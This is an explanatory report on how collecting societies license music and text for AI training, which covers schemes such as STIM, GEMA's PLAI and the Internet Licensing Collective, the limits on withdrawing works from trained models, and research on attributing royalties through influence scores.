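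In *Isaac Hayes Enterprises, LLC v. Donald John Trump* (2024), a judge in the Northern District of Georgia granted Hayes's estate most of what it wanted and barred the Trump campaign from using one of his songs in future without a valid licence. To get this order before trial, the estate had to show a harm that money could not repair. It argued that association with Trump would damage its brand and might put off other licensees, and the judge agreed that "mere damages" could not remedy this. The campaign had said that an order would restrict political speech, but the judge saw no evidence that Trump needed this song to express his views.

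The estate had also asked the campaign to take down videos of past events in which the song could be heard. The judge refused to order this, because "for now" he saw no comparable imminent risk in leaving them online. He did not decide whether the videos were fair use.

The campaign's lawyers later stopped arguing that it had a valid BMI licence, as Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump and Isaac Hayes estate reach settlement in copyright case* reports. The heirs dropped the case for good in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Isaac Hayes Heirs Drop Suit Against Trump Over 'Hold On' Use* (2026), so no court gave a final judgment. The order also leaves open how a songwriter's objection fits with decrees that oblige ASCAP and BMI to license their whole repertoires, because the campaign had accepted the exclusion clause in its contract and the judge didn't discuss the decrees.

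Still, this is the closest precedent in music licensing for an objection about association. The objector doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. One co-writer's objection was enough to remove the whole song. Without the clause, a songwriter would have to rely on something like a false-endorsement claim, which requires showing that people would likely be confused about whether she supports the candidate. The Congressional Research Service thinks that background music at a rally would rarely cause such confusion, although repeated use as a candidate's signature tune might.

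### Uses that need her permission, and one that doesn't

The campaign's BMI licence does not allow it to put the ballad in a television advertisement. Fixing music to moving pictures requires a synchronization licence from the owners of the composition and a second licence from the owners of the recording. Gervais and Finlay give a television theme as an example of a use valuable enough to justify a separate negotiation. The songwriter can refuse a synchronization licence for any reason, including dislike of the product or the script. Daft Punk wanted to keep their audiovisual rights because they made their own videos and wanted to control how their music appeared with images.

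Dramatic performance is also outside the licence. ASCAP's decree covers only the right to perform works "in a nondramatic manner", so a theatre that builds a musical around the ballad needs permission from her or her publisher. The decree also lets a member direct ASCAP to restrict performances of a work where this is reasonable to protect the work from "indiscriminate performances" or to protect the value of the rights. This exception is narrow, and it did not help the publishers in the Pandora case.

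Under American law, a songwriter cannot block cover recordings of a song once the copyright owner has allowed a recording of it to be released in the United States. Section 115 of the Copyright Act then lets anyone else record and sell a new version after giving notice and paying a royalty set by the Copyright Royalty Judges. Congress created the first form of this licence in 1909, for piano rolls, because it feared that one manufacturer would buy exclusive rights to most popular songs.

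The songwriter therefore decides who makes the first recording, but not later ones. Later performers may arrange the song to suit their own style, but may not change its basic melody or fundamental character. The licence also covers only sound. In *ABKCO v. Stellar Records* (1996), the Second Circuit sided with the owner of several Rolling Stones songs against a karaoke company that had relied on the cover licence to sell discs displaying the lyrics.

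Training an AI model involves copying songs, so a society that manages only public performance rights has no right to license the training. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, explains that the EU's reproduction right includes even temporary copies, and that the exception for transient copies probably doesn't apply to machine learning. A performing-rights organization that wants to offer an AI licence may therefore need a new mandate from its members, and each member could refuse to give it.

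### Withdrawing a song after training

A radio station needs permission every time it plays a songwriter's ballad. If she withdraws it, the station can no longer play it once the existing licence ends, and she loses the royalties from those plays until she licenses it again.

An AI developer may need the ballad only while training the model. Suppose a society licenses the ballad in March, the developer trains a model in April, and the songwriter leaves the society on 31 December. From January, the developer can no longer use the ballad to train another model under that licence. But the April model keeps whatever it learned from the ballad, and customers can continue using the model for years. Unless the AI licence has its own terms for this situation, the songwriter gives up future income without changing the existing model. A non-member who opted out of an extended collective licence after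 training would have the same problem.

Under the directive, she keeps her claim to amounts due under a licence granted before she left, which might help her a little. If the developer pays the society a share of its revenue each year for the April model, she can reasonably argue that part of that money is still hers. If it paid a single fee for training, there is nothing more to collect.

DMX's formula, which lowered the blanket fee in proportion to plays that DMX had paid for elsewhere, would work badly for AI training. If songwriters withdrew a tenth of a licensed catalogue after training, the developer might ask for a tenth off the fee, even though its model would still benefit from having been trained on their songs.

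The contrast between radio and AI is only partial, because developers regularly replace their models. If each new model needs fresh permission, refusing gives a songwriter some leverage each time. How much depends on how badly the developer wants the music. A developer will rarely miss one ballad among millions of songs, but is more likely to miss a major publisher's whole catalogue.

Synchronization may be the better comparison. A film producer puts a song into a lasting product once and needs the songwriter's consent for that particular film. She has to consider the use beforehand because she normally cannot have the song cut after the film is released. Training also uses songs once to make a lasting product, which is an argument for asking each songwriter first. But a film producer may need permission for a dozen songs, while an AI developer may need it for millions, and blanket licences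 were meant to solve that problem.

An objection about association is even harder to apply to AI training. BMI could exclude "Hold On, I'm Comin'" with an email because the campaign only had to drop one title from its playlist. Suppose a campaign asks an AI music generator for a rally song in the style of our songwriter's ballads. She may object for the same reason as Hayes's estate, but the campaign isn't playing any of her songs, so there is no title to exclude. The company could block prompts that contain her name. To keep her songs from contributing to the model at all, she would have had to refuse before it was trained.

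## Which collective licences for AI training exist, and what can creators take back?

Members of the Swedish society STIM can decide song by song whether to allow AI training. In May 2026, STIM's general meeting created a separate category of rights for AI, and STIM now manages these rights for every member who doesn't withdraw them. No song enters an AI licence automatically. Under STIM's rules (STIM, 2026), songwriters can approve particular songs, approve none while STIM continues to monitor their rights, or withdraw the whole category and manage it some other way.

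She has no such choice over radio. STIM tells prospective members that exceptions for individual songs are "not feasible" in its ordinary licences, because administering them would use up money meant for royalties. Exceptions probably cost less to administer for AI training, because an AI company can receive a fixed set of files before it starts, and STIM can leave the ballad out of that set, whereas a radio station may play any song at any time.

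### STIM's licence for music generators

STIM launched its AI licence in September 2025. The first company to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, announced the deal in *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* and described the repertoire as deliberately limited. STIM asked songwriters and publishers individually and included only those who agreed. These rightsholders also control the recordings, which STIM normally doesn't license. In *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, STIM warns that a songwriter who wants to join later will need permission from any co-writers and from whoever owns the recording.

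STIM's *License for AI services* lets an AI company copy songs, analyse their structure and patterns, and train a model on them. The company's customers may generate music and send it to streaming services, but large advertising campaigns and uses in television, radio or film need a separate agreement each time. The company must also label the output as AI-generated and make sure that the output doesn't erode the royalty pool that pays for conventional music. STIM's published terms include no test for when that has happened.

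STIM has two ways of dividing the money, and it splits the training money equally among all the works in the licence. If it had 1,000,000 kronor to distribute for training on 10,000 songs, each song would earn 100 kronor, however popular it was.

Paying per work makes some sense, since training produces no count of plays to divide the money by. But it favours people who produce songs in bulk. STIM hand-picks its repertoire, which keeps such people out for now. A larger scheme would have to screen works or limit how many each person could add.

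Money from generated music is supposed to be divided according to how much each song influenced the output. The company must use an attribution provider that STIM approves, such as the Swedish firm Sureel, to estimate this influence. STIM wants these analyses monthly at first so that it can evaluate the technology, which it calls "relatively new and untested". Where attribution gives no reliable basis, STIM will divide the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data, but it has published no formula for this. If the service used every song about equally, the result would presumably be close to the equal split for training.

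In its announcement, CISAC is much more confident and promises that each output can be traced to the works that influenced it. STIM's own account, which includes a fallback, is probably the better guide to what songwriters should expect.

STIM justifies charging for outputs by arguing that the influence of the original works remains in the generated music. This stretches copyright law, which doesn't protect style, but Songfox agreed to the terms in return for the music, so songwriters can be paid for that influence anyway. A company that trains on their songs without signing isn't bound to pay for their influence.

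The company must obtain a new licence to retrain its model in a new version or train it further. This is the most useful term for a songwriter who changes her mind, because it gives her a chance to keep the ballad out of the next version. It is unclear how good that chance is, because STIM describes approving a work for "future AI licenses", and one approval might cover several of them.

The published terms contain no provision for deleting the existing version of the model, making it unlearn a song, or retiring it after a certain number of years. Any one of the ballad's co-writers can keep the song out of training by withholding consent beforehand, but the terms give them no way to remove it afterwards, even if they all agree.

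In *Why should I, as a songwriter, allow my works to be included*, STIM gives a partly political reason to join. Many AI services already use music without permission or payment, and a working licence would show lawmakers that there is an alternative. That is a reasonable motive, but the first songwriters to join have to accept a lasting use of their songs while STIM is still testing how to pay for it.

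### GEMA's asking price and its smaller product

The German society GEMA introduced a licensing model for generative AI in September 2024, a year before STIM launched its licence. The first component, set out in GEMA's *Two components*, is a 30% share of an AI company's net income from a generative model or system. A company with little or no income would pay a minimum that depends on how much music its model produces. The second component covers later uses of the generated music, such as background music in a shop. GEMA wants the owners of the original songs to receive at least the share of that income that human-made music would have earned.

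Thirty percent is far above the 2.20% of revenue that American radio stations pay BMI, though stations also need licences from other societies. GEMA argues that training a generator is the most intensive way to use music, and that the generator's output competes with the songs it was trained on. The Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the Challenges facing Collective Management Organizations in the EU* (2025), which summarizes replies from 24 member states, found no established framework for valuing works used in training. Some respondents suggested a percentage of income, such as 30%, and others preferred flat rates.

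GEMA names no company that has accepted these terms. Its general counsel, Kai Welp, linked progress on licences for generative services to a lawsuit against the music generator Suno. The 30% is therefore an asking price, and collecting societies' asking prices can fall substantially, as ASCAP's did in its dispute with DMX.

GEMA's licence model charges for output generated for the German market, wherever the training took place. This could help a songwriter who regrets taking part, because an AI company would keep paying for an old model as long as it sold the output. Her ballad might stay in the weights, but she could have a claim to continuing income. GEMA's description of the licence model doesn't include the distribution rules that would determine whether she receives any after leaving GEMA.

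In July 2026 GEMA began selling PLAI by GEMA, a dataset that combines sound files, descriptions of the music, and the rights to both compositions and recordings. GEMA says it contains about 57,000 works and 178,000 audio files in more than 60 genres. It includes production music, made for films, advertisements and broadcasts, and selected works from GEMA's repertoire. Five music companies supply the recordings.

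The first customer, Klangio, makes software that transcribes recordings into sheet music. GEMA aims the dataset at tools like this, which help musicians and whose output doesn't compete with the music used in training. This comes closer than any royalty formula to meeting a songwriter's objection to imitation, because transcription software doesn't write new songs. However, GEMA's announcement mentions no contract clause that would stop a customer from later using the same files to build a music generator.

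Contributors to PLAI receive "proportionate, appropriate remuneration", but GEMA gives no formula or amounts. It also doesn't say whether each songwriter approved the use of their work, or what happens to Klangio's models if a contributor leaves.

### Refusing first and licensing afterwards

GEMA also opts its members' works out of AI training. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis without asking or paying. For commercial uses, the exception doesn't apply if the rights holder reserves their rights. GEMA's *Text and data mining* declares this opt-out for all the works GEMA represents, under section 44b(3) of the German Copyright Act, and invites companies that want to use them to get in touch.

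With an opt-out in place, an AI company needs permission to train on the ballad whether or not the exception covers generative AI training, which GEMA regards as unsettled. If the exception does cover it, only the opt-out prevents the company from using the ballad for free and leaving GEMA with no licence to sell. If it doesn't, the company needs permission anyway, and GEMA loses nothing by opting out. GEMA can therefore opt out before the law is settled.

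A rights reservation on GEMA's website won't appear in most of the places where AI companies find music. Several societies told the Council of the EU that these companies collect recordings from elsewhere online, and that societies can't attach a reservation to those recordings because they don't manage the rights in them. GEMA partly addresses this by requiring licensees that make its repertoire available, such as broadcasters and online services, to declare the reservation in machine-readable form too, though some crawlers will still ignore it.

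The arrangement also lets the society both refuse and permit AI training on its members' behalf. The French society SACEM declared a similar opt-out, and Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining* raises the question of whether members who object to AI would then be bound by the licences SACEM hoped to negotiate. SACEM's members assign it their rights when they join, but the article expresses doubt that this is enough and suggests that SACEM may need specific authorization. A songwriter might want her society to opt her out of AI training without also letting it license her work later. STIM avoids this problem by requiring approval for each work separately, though this makes its catalogue smaller.

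### Licences for text

Text licences often cover uses other than training. One is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. Another is pasting an article into a prompt, as office workers do. Neither use needs to change the model's weights, so withdrawing an article can stop later uses of it.

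In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) planned to launch a licence for all these uses in the third quarter of 2025, but missed that date. In March 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Publishers' Licensing Services, one of CLA's partners, had just begun asking publishers to opt in. CLA had built a store of content for AI companies and was in early discussions with some of them. According to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, publishers can choose which works to include and whether to allow training, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) or RAG.

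CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* also offers AI companies an indemnity against certain infringement claims from third parties. CLA has not published a price for the training licence, a method for dividing the fees or a rule on what happens to a trained model when a publisher leaves. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the licence would cover text only. The illustrator of a picture book would therefore get nothing for the pictures, though its writer might get something for the words.

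CLA's ordinary business licence has covered the use of works in prompts since May 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* notes that the licence excludes tools that train on the prompts. This exclusion keeps a temporary permission from accidentally becoming permanent.

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States offers two licences that cover AI training, which its chief executive described in *Comments of Tracey Armstrong, President and CEO* (2025). An annual licence lets a company train AI on the covered works for internal use only. The newer AI Systems Training License also covers AI systems that the company offers to others, and certain outputs. Both are voluntary, opt-in and non-exclusive, so a publisher can still make its own deals. Armstrong says rightsholders receive royalties, but she gives no rates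 and names no buyer of the newer licence.

Australia's Copyright Agency does not yet offer a licence for AI training. In *Collective licensing for AI* (2026), it reports that businesses have been able to use licensed news in prompts since May 2025. The agency planned to add other works, such as journal articles, in mid-2026, and was still consulting its members about training. Unlike CLA's training scheme, the prompt licence includes most participating members by default. They can opt out at any time by unticking a box in their online account, according to the agency's *Managing participation in Annual Business Licence extension to staff use of AI* (2024).

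### The Internet Licensing Collective

The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, is the largest attempt to copy the music societies. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a website post machine-readable terms for AI companies. The collective complained in *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, its evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, that a robots.txt file often forces publishers to choose between blocking AI and staying visible in web search. With RSL, a publisher can allow search, forbid training and ask for payment for AI summaries. But companies can ignore these terms too, and Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* pointed out that the standard had no real enforcement behind it.

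The collective got its first licensee in November 2026, while changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC). Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo will pay a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine. The fee is a percentage of revenue that rises as revenue grows, so that new companies can start cheaply. Neither side has disclosed the amount. A Japanese trade report, 久遠 (2026), *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*, says that more than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part.

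Payments depend on how much of an article Scout uses in an answer and whether the answer credits the publisher, according to Deck (2026), quoting Guaglione's article for Nieman Lab. An article used only to check a fact may earn less. A computer can log these uses, as it does radio plays, so the ILC doesn't need to measure influence.

ILC members have unusually broad rights to leave. John Boyden, then RSL's head of partnerships, told Veseling (2026) in *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* that a publisher can join one month and leave the next. According to the Reuters Institute, publishers would also be able to add or withdraw particular content in real time and opt out of licences with particular AI companies. The music publishers in the Pandora case sought similar rights but didn't get them.

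These rights work well for search, where Yahoo looks up articles again for each answer. The collective has not announced any term that would let a departing publisher remove its articles from a model already trained on them.

Yahoo, the first customer, had joined the collective as a publisher when it launched, so its decision to pay is weaker evidence of demand than a deal with an AI company that had no stake in the collective's success. Guaglione also cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but this figure comes from an economic model rather than from prices anyone has paid.

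### The terms side by side

STIM's named licensee is Songfox, PLAI's is Klangio and the ILC's is Yahoo. GEMA, CLA and CCC have named no licensees for their licences to train generative models. No society's announcement states how much a creator has received for AI training. Despite its title, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ILC had not yet made its first payments when the Yahoo deal became public.

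In the table, "not stated" means that the society's published description contains no such term. The contracts themselves may go further.

| Scheme | Works covered | Opt-in or opt-out | Payment for training | Payment for outputs | Attribution | Effect of withdrawal on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Small selected repertoire, with recordings | Opt-in for each work | Equal share per work | Share based on influence, or on use in training if that is unreliable | Required, from a provider STIM approves | Not stated; retraining needs a new licence |
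| GEMA's two-component model | Musical works GEMA represents | Members' choice not stated | 30% of net income covers training and generation, with a minimum | Included in the 30%, plus a share of later uses | Not stated | Not stated |
| PLAI by GEMA | About 57,000 works | Music companies join by agreement; songwriters' choice not stated | "Proportionate", no formula given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
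| CLA training licence | Text from participating publishers | Opt-in, by work and type of use | Fee not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CCC AI Systems Training License | Works of participating rightsholders | Opt-in | Royalties, rate not stated | Certain outputs covered; separate payment not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copyright Agency | News for use in prompts, with other works planned | Most participating members included unless they opt out | No training licence yet | Prompt use covered by the business licence | Not stated | No training licence yet |
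| ILC (formerly RSL Collective) | Content from over 3,000 media brands and publishers | Opt-in; members can leave monthly | Not stated for the Yahoo deal | Share of a blanket fee, weighted by use and credit | Based on use and credit in answers | Not stated |

Withdrawal, shown in the last column, is the weakest part of every scheme. The societies may have left it out because AI companies would resist it, because nobody could promise to carry it out, or because their first concern was getting paid at all. A songwriter comparing these offers should assume that she can't undo training that has already happened.

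### The works that nobody has licensed

Voluntary licences cover only the people who join, so their catalogues can be small. PLAI's 57,000 works are about 0.1% of the 53 million in the Mechanical Licensing Collective's database. That may be plenty for a transcription tool, but a company that wants to train a general music generator on most of the world's popular songs can't get them from PLAI or STIM's pilot.

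Shared ownership leaves a scheme with a smaller share of songs than of rightsholders. Suppose two people wrote a song, a record company owns the recording, and each of the three has a 50% chance of joining a scheme, independently of the others. The chance that all three join is 12.5%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 51%, so a scheme that most rightsholders join could still be missing about half of these songs.

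AI companies have used the difficulty of getting permission for so many works as an argument against licensing. Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, told Tobitt that collective licensing organizations had 40 years' experience of licensing works on that scale. He argued that large publishers can make their own deals, while a collective licence brings in specialist publishers that AI companies would struggle to find and negotiate with separately. Boyden said an AI company could sign one agreement with the collective instead of 100,000 with publishers.

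They are right that a society makes it cheaper to license its members' works. The ILC's membership has also grown quickly, since its predecessor had only about 50 partners in late 2025. But neither point gives an AI company permission to use the works of people who haven't joined. West's best answer is that the company may not need all of those works, because reliable, specialized writing is becoming harder to collect without a deal. This is more persuasive for a legal or medical tool than for a general model whose developer wants almost everything.

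Full coverage might not be enough to secure licences either. The DPCMO, a Danish collective, represents almost all of the country's news industry, so an AI company could license nearly all Danish news in one deal. The Reuters Institute reports that the DPCMO has agreements with several search engines and with ProRata, a smaller AI company, but none with most of the major generative AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google (for Gemini) don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for them. An AI company that already has the articles and thinks it can keep using them for free gains little from an easier way to license them.

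Most of the European collecting societies that gave their views to the Council of the EU in 2025 also said AI companies were reluctant to negotiate. Some thought negotiation was often pointless because the companies had already used the works. Many wanted extended collective licensing, which would cover non-members' works too. Other stakeholders objected that this could hold back the market and override copyright owners who prefer to license individually.

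Some respondents also wanted the law to require AI companies to make their models unlearn works and to erase data they had already collected. None of the seven schemes offers this to creators whose works are already in a model.

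## Can payment follow the works that influenced an AI output?

STIM's licence divides some of the money from generated music according to how much each song influenced that music, using technology that STIM calls untested. Researchers have begun to test such technology, and the results so far support simpler ways of dividing the money.

A payment scheme could use three kinds of evidence, which *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares. An influence estimate concerns what the model learned from a song during training. A resemblance search compares the finished output with the training songs. An input record lists the recordings that a user gave the generator to work from. These can identify different people. A model may have learned a rhythm from our songwriter's ballad and used it in a dance track that sounds nothing like her. Another output may sound like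 the ballad only because both use the same four chords.

### What influence means

A training song's influence on an output is the difference its absence would have made. Suppose a music generator whose training data included a certain ballad has produced a new song. To measure the ballad's influence, someone would train a second model from scratch on the same data without the ballad, then compare how well the two models predict the new song. The usual measure is the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. If the loss is 2.00 for the original model and 2.03 for the second, the ballad's influence is 0.03. A negative result would mean that the ballad made this output less likely.

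Scoring a whole dataset this way requires training a new model for each song. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 115,000 tracks. If each training run took a day, running them one after another would take 315 years.

Even then, the answers would be uncertain because training involves chance. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* that the measured effect of removing a single item can vary from one retraining run to the next. Researchers therefore often remove a large group of high-scoring items at once, retrain, and compare the result with removing a random group of the same size. This can confirm that a method finds influential songs in general, but not that the ballad deserves twice as much payment as the next song on the list.

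Under this definition, a songwriter could also get a low score, and therefore a low payment, because so many people copied her. Suppose the dataset contains the ballad and fifty close imitations of it. Removing the ballad alone changes little, because the model learns nearly the same thing from the imitations. Equal division avoids this problem, but it would also pay each of the fifty imitators as much as the songwriter.

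### Comparing gradients

The most common shortcut compares gradients in the existing model. A song's gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's prediction of the song. If the ballad's gradient points in the same direction as the output's, a training step on the ballad would also have made the output more likely.

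Suppose a model has only two weights, the ballad's gradient is (2, 1) and the output's is (3, −1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, which is the ballad's score. A second song with gradient (−1, 2) scores −5, because training on it pushed the model away from the output. A third song with gradient (20, 10) scores 50. It pushes the model in the same direction as the ballad but ten times as hard, perhaps only because the model predicts it badly.

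Real models have too many weights to store a full gradient for every song. TRAK compresses each gradient with random projections, which roughly preserve how gradients compare, and can average the results over several trained models. LoGra compresses gradients in a way that suits very large models. Both also correct for how the rest of the training data limits how much one song can change the weights, and EKFAC approximates that correction efficiently.

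Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, tested how well such scores match the effects of retraining. They compared four gradient methods on a small model of piano music, with 5,000 training segments and 178 outputs, using published results from models that other researchers had retrained on random subsets of the data. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.318 for TRAK, averaged over ten models, and between 0.089 and 0.149 for three simpler methods. A perfect method would get 1. TRAK's scores clearly contain some information, but songwriters whose income depended on them could reasonably object that they are inaccurate.

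Many gradient methods wrongly rank a few training items near the top for almost every output, as with the third song above. These items have large gradients and are often outliers or items that the model predicts poorly. If a licence based payments on these scores, the same few tracks would earn money whether the user asked for a lullaby or a march.

In *Functional Dependency*, Han and colleagues propose splitting each score into three parts: the song's average score across all outputs, what it adds for a cluster of similar outputs, and a remainder specific to a single output. They trained four music generators further on 10,000 tracks and produced 480 outputs from each. For every model and method they tried, the scores contained a part common to all outputs and a part common to a cluster.

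The common part may reflect a real contribution. When the researchers removed the items that scored highest on it and retrained the model, the model's general behaviour changed more than after removing random items. A licence could reasonably pay for that kind of contribution out of its training money, and use only the specific part to divide the money from each output. Paying by the undivided score would probably be worse than dividing the money equally, because the undivided score rewards tracks for being hard to predict.

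### Making a model unlearn its own output

Machine unlearning is normally used to make a model forget something permanently, but Choi and colleagues use it to estimate which training tracks influenced an AI-generated song. They make the model forget the generated song, then check which training tracks it performs worse on. The reverse, making the model forget a training track and testing whether it could still produce the song, would require a separate round of unlearning for each of the 115,000 training tracks.

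For each output, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts that output less well, while restraining changes to the weights that matter most for the rest of the training data. They then measure the loss on every training track again:

Influence score = loss on the training track after unlearning − loss before unlearning

If the model's loss rises more on the ballad than on any other track, the ballad gets the highest score. The method assumes that if making the model forget the output raises its loss on the ballad, training it without the ballad would also have made it worse at producing the output.

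Choi and colleagues tested the method on 40 tracks from the training set. They made the model unlearn each track and checked whether that track was the most affected. With one group of settings, the unlearned track ranked about 6,600th on average. The results were worst for short tracks, which had been padded with silence to two minutes, so the model was mostly unlearning silence. After the researchers excluded the silence from the unlearning step, every unlearned track ranked first.

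This test is easy because the right answer is an exact copy of what was just removed from the model. A generated song usually has no exact copy in the training data. Choi and colleagues did not retrain the model to check the scores for the 16 songs they generated.

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on images. They generated images in batches of 20. For each image, they removed the 2% of the training set that an attribution method rated most influential, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the images again from the same random starting points. If the method had picked the right items, the new images should differ from the old ones more than they would after random removals. On their scale, 0.5 means no better than random and 1 means perfect separation.

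The unlearning method that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on the three image datasets, close to chance. D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for this type of model, scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and a new unlearning method from Serrà and colleagues scored between 0.76 and 0.90. The new method keeps training on the original data while it unlearns the output, and stops once the model predicts that output about as badly as an untrained model would. It also uses the same random noise for the measurements before and after unlearning, which made the largest difference to its accuracy.

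The images were small, at most 64 pixels square. Serrà and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, so the comparison may favor their own. The older method might also do better on music with the settings that Choi and colleagues chose. Attribution by unlearning still looks promising, but the version that researchers have applied to a large music model has yet to pass a serious test.

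Cost is the other obstacle. For each generated song, Choi and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one high-end chip for the unlearning step, then five hours on eight chips to measure the training tracks again. This costs about $250 a song, according to Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026). A service that generated 1,000 songs a day would pay $250,000 a day to work out who should share the revenue, whereas dividing it equally would require none of this computation. A collecting society could instead sample the outputs, as societies have sampled radio plays, and attribute 100 songs a month for $25,000, but this would add sampling error to any error in the method itself.

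Complete Music Update was also sceptical of press reports that the technology could label a song as 30% Beatles and 10% Queen. The method scores each training track, but Choi and colleagues did not attempt the further work needed to turn those scores into percentages for artists.

### Searching for songs that sound alike

A resemblance search takes much less computation and doesn't require the AI company's cooperation. A separate program, called an audio encoder, turns each song into a list of numbers, and the search finds the training songs whose numbers are closest to the output's.

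This works reasonably well when the output reproduces a song. For influence in general, it has two weaknesses. First, as Han and colleagues point out in *ARIA*, the ranking depends on what the encoder captures, which may be the sound of the instruments rather than the melody. Second, resemblance is often a poor guide to influence. The *Functional Dependency* study describes earlier research on music models in which resemblance and influence agreed about the most influential tracks but matched poorly on average. In that research, some tracks that closely resembled an output had made the model less likely to produce it.

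Payment by resemblance would therefore tend to favour songs built from common musical elements, because many outputs will sound like them regardless of what the model learned from them. The model might learn more from an unusual song but produce fewer outputs that resemble it. A resemblance search is clearly fairer than equal division when an output copies the ballad's melody, because it pays the person whose work the model reproduced. It isn't obviously better for the larger number of outputs that copy nobody in particular.

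### How accurate does a score have to be?

When a songwriter's royalty depends on a noisy attribution score, part of her income depends on luck, even if the score is right on average, and she may prefer a smaller guaranteed amount. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out how much of a creator's pay should depend on attribution, given how noisy it is. In their model, a company pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty on the revenue that the attribution method credits to her catalogue.

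They begin with a quantity called informativeness:

I = Cov(measured, true) / Var(measured)

The numerator is the covariance of the measured and true contributions, or how much they rise and fall together. The denominator is the variance of the measured contribution, or how much it varies in total. Informativeness is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for a useless one. If informativeness is 0.5 and a catalogue's measured contribution is 10 points above average, the best guess is that its true contribution is 5 points above average.

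A higher royalty rate makes pay follow contribution more closely, but it also exposes the creator to more noise. The researchers weigh one against the other by choosing the rate that maximizes:

rate × Cov(measured, true) − (α / 2) × rate² × Var(measured)

Here α is the creator's risk aversion, or how strongly she prefers steady payments. (Revenue multiplies both terms by the same amount, so it drops out.) The expression is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when the rate equals Cov(measured, true) / (α × Var(measured)). That gives a simple rule:

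Royalty rate = I / α, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Informativeness (I) depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the measurement error. If the errors are random and unrelated to the true contribution, I = SNR / (1 + SNR). The table uses α = 2, as Zhang and colleagues do for their main results.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate | Extra royalty when attributed revenue rises by $10,000 |
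|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.045 | $455 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.024 | $238 |

As the noise grows, the royalty shrinks towards nothing and the fixed fee makes up nearly all of the payment.

The rule is a benchmark for people who want pay to match contribution. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a profit-maximizing company would offer no royalty, even with perfect attribution. A royalty makes the creator's income uncertain, and the company would have to raise the fixed fee to compensate her. Songwriters will probably receive influence-based royalties only if a collecting society or a legislature insists on them.

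The model relies on several assumptions that would be hard to meet in real music licensing. In the model, each catalogue has a single owner, which isn't true of a song with two writers and a record company. Catalogues don't overlap, and each enters the licence whole or not at all. Both sides know how accurate the attribution is. Creators care only about the average and variance of their pay, and they decide once whether to take part. The company's total revenue doesn't depend on any one catalogue's score.

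Risk aversion (α) also matters a great deal, and its value of 2 is an assumption. A record company with thousands of artists can probably tolerate more variation in income than a songwriter who lives off one ballad. If the company's α is 1 and hers is 2, its royalty rate under the rule is twice hers for equally accurate attribution. That may be efficient, but it would leave large companies with more of the gains if AI music became very profitable.

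The rule also assumes that each creator's contribution is fixed. In an extension where royalties encourage more effort, the best rate in a three-creator example was about 0.98, far above the benchmark. This is a stronger reason to pay royalties when a licence is meant to encourage new music than when it covers a ballad finished years ago.

### Tests on 122 catalogues

Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate current attribution methods are. For audio, they took Stable Audio Open, a publicly available generator, and trained it further on 475 tracks by 22 artists. They repeated this training 22 times, each time leaving out one artist's whole catalogue. They then measured how much worse each of the reduced models predicted 200 outputs from the full model. This gave them the true contribution of each catalogue, which they compared with estimates from two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

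EKFAC and D-TRAK both did poorly. When they ranked the 22 artists by their contribution to an output, the average correlation with the true ranking was about 0.05. Correlations that used the sizes of the scores were higher, at 0.19 for EKFAC and 0.18 for D-TRAK. For 6 of the artists under EKFAC and 3 under D-TRAK, the scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose.

With α = 2, no artist's attribution was accurate enough to justify a contract made up mainly of royalties. One artist, with a 31-track classical catalogue, would have qualified under D-TRAK if α were 1 or less. The median signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 (last row of the table above). It would need to be 25 to 40 times higher to get halfway from no attribution to perfect attribution.

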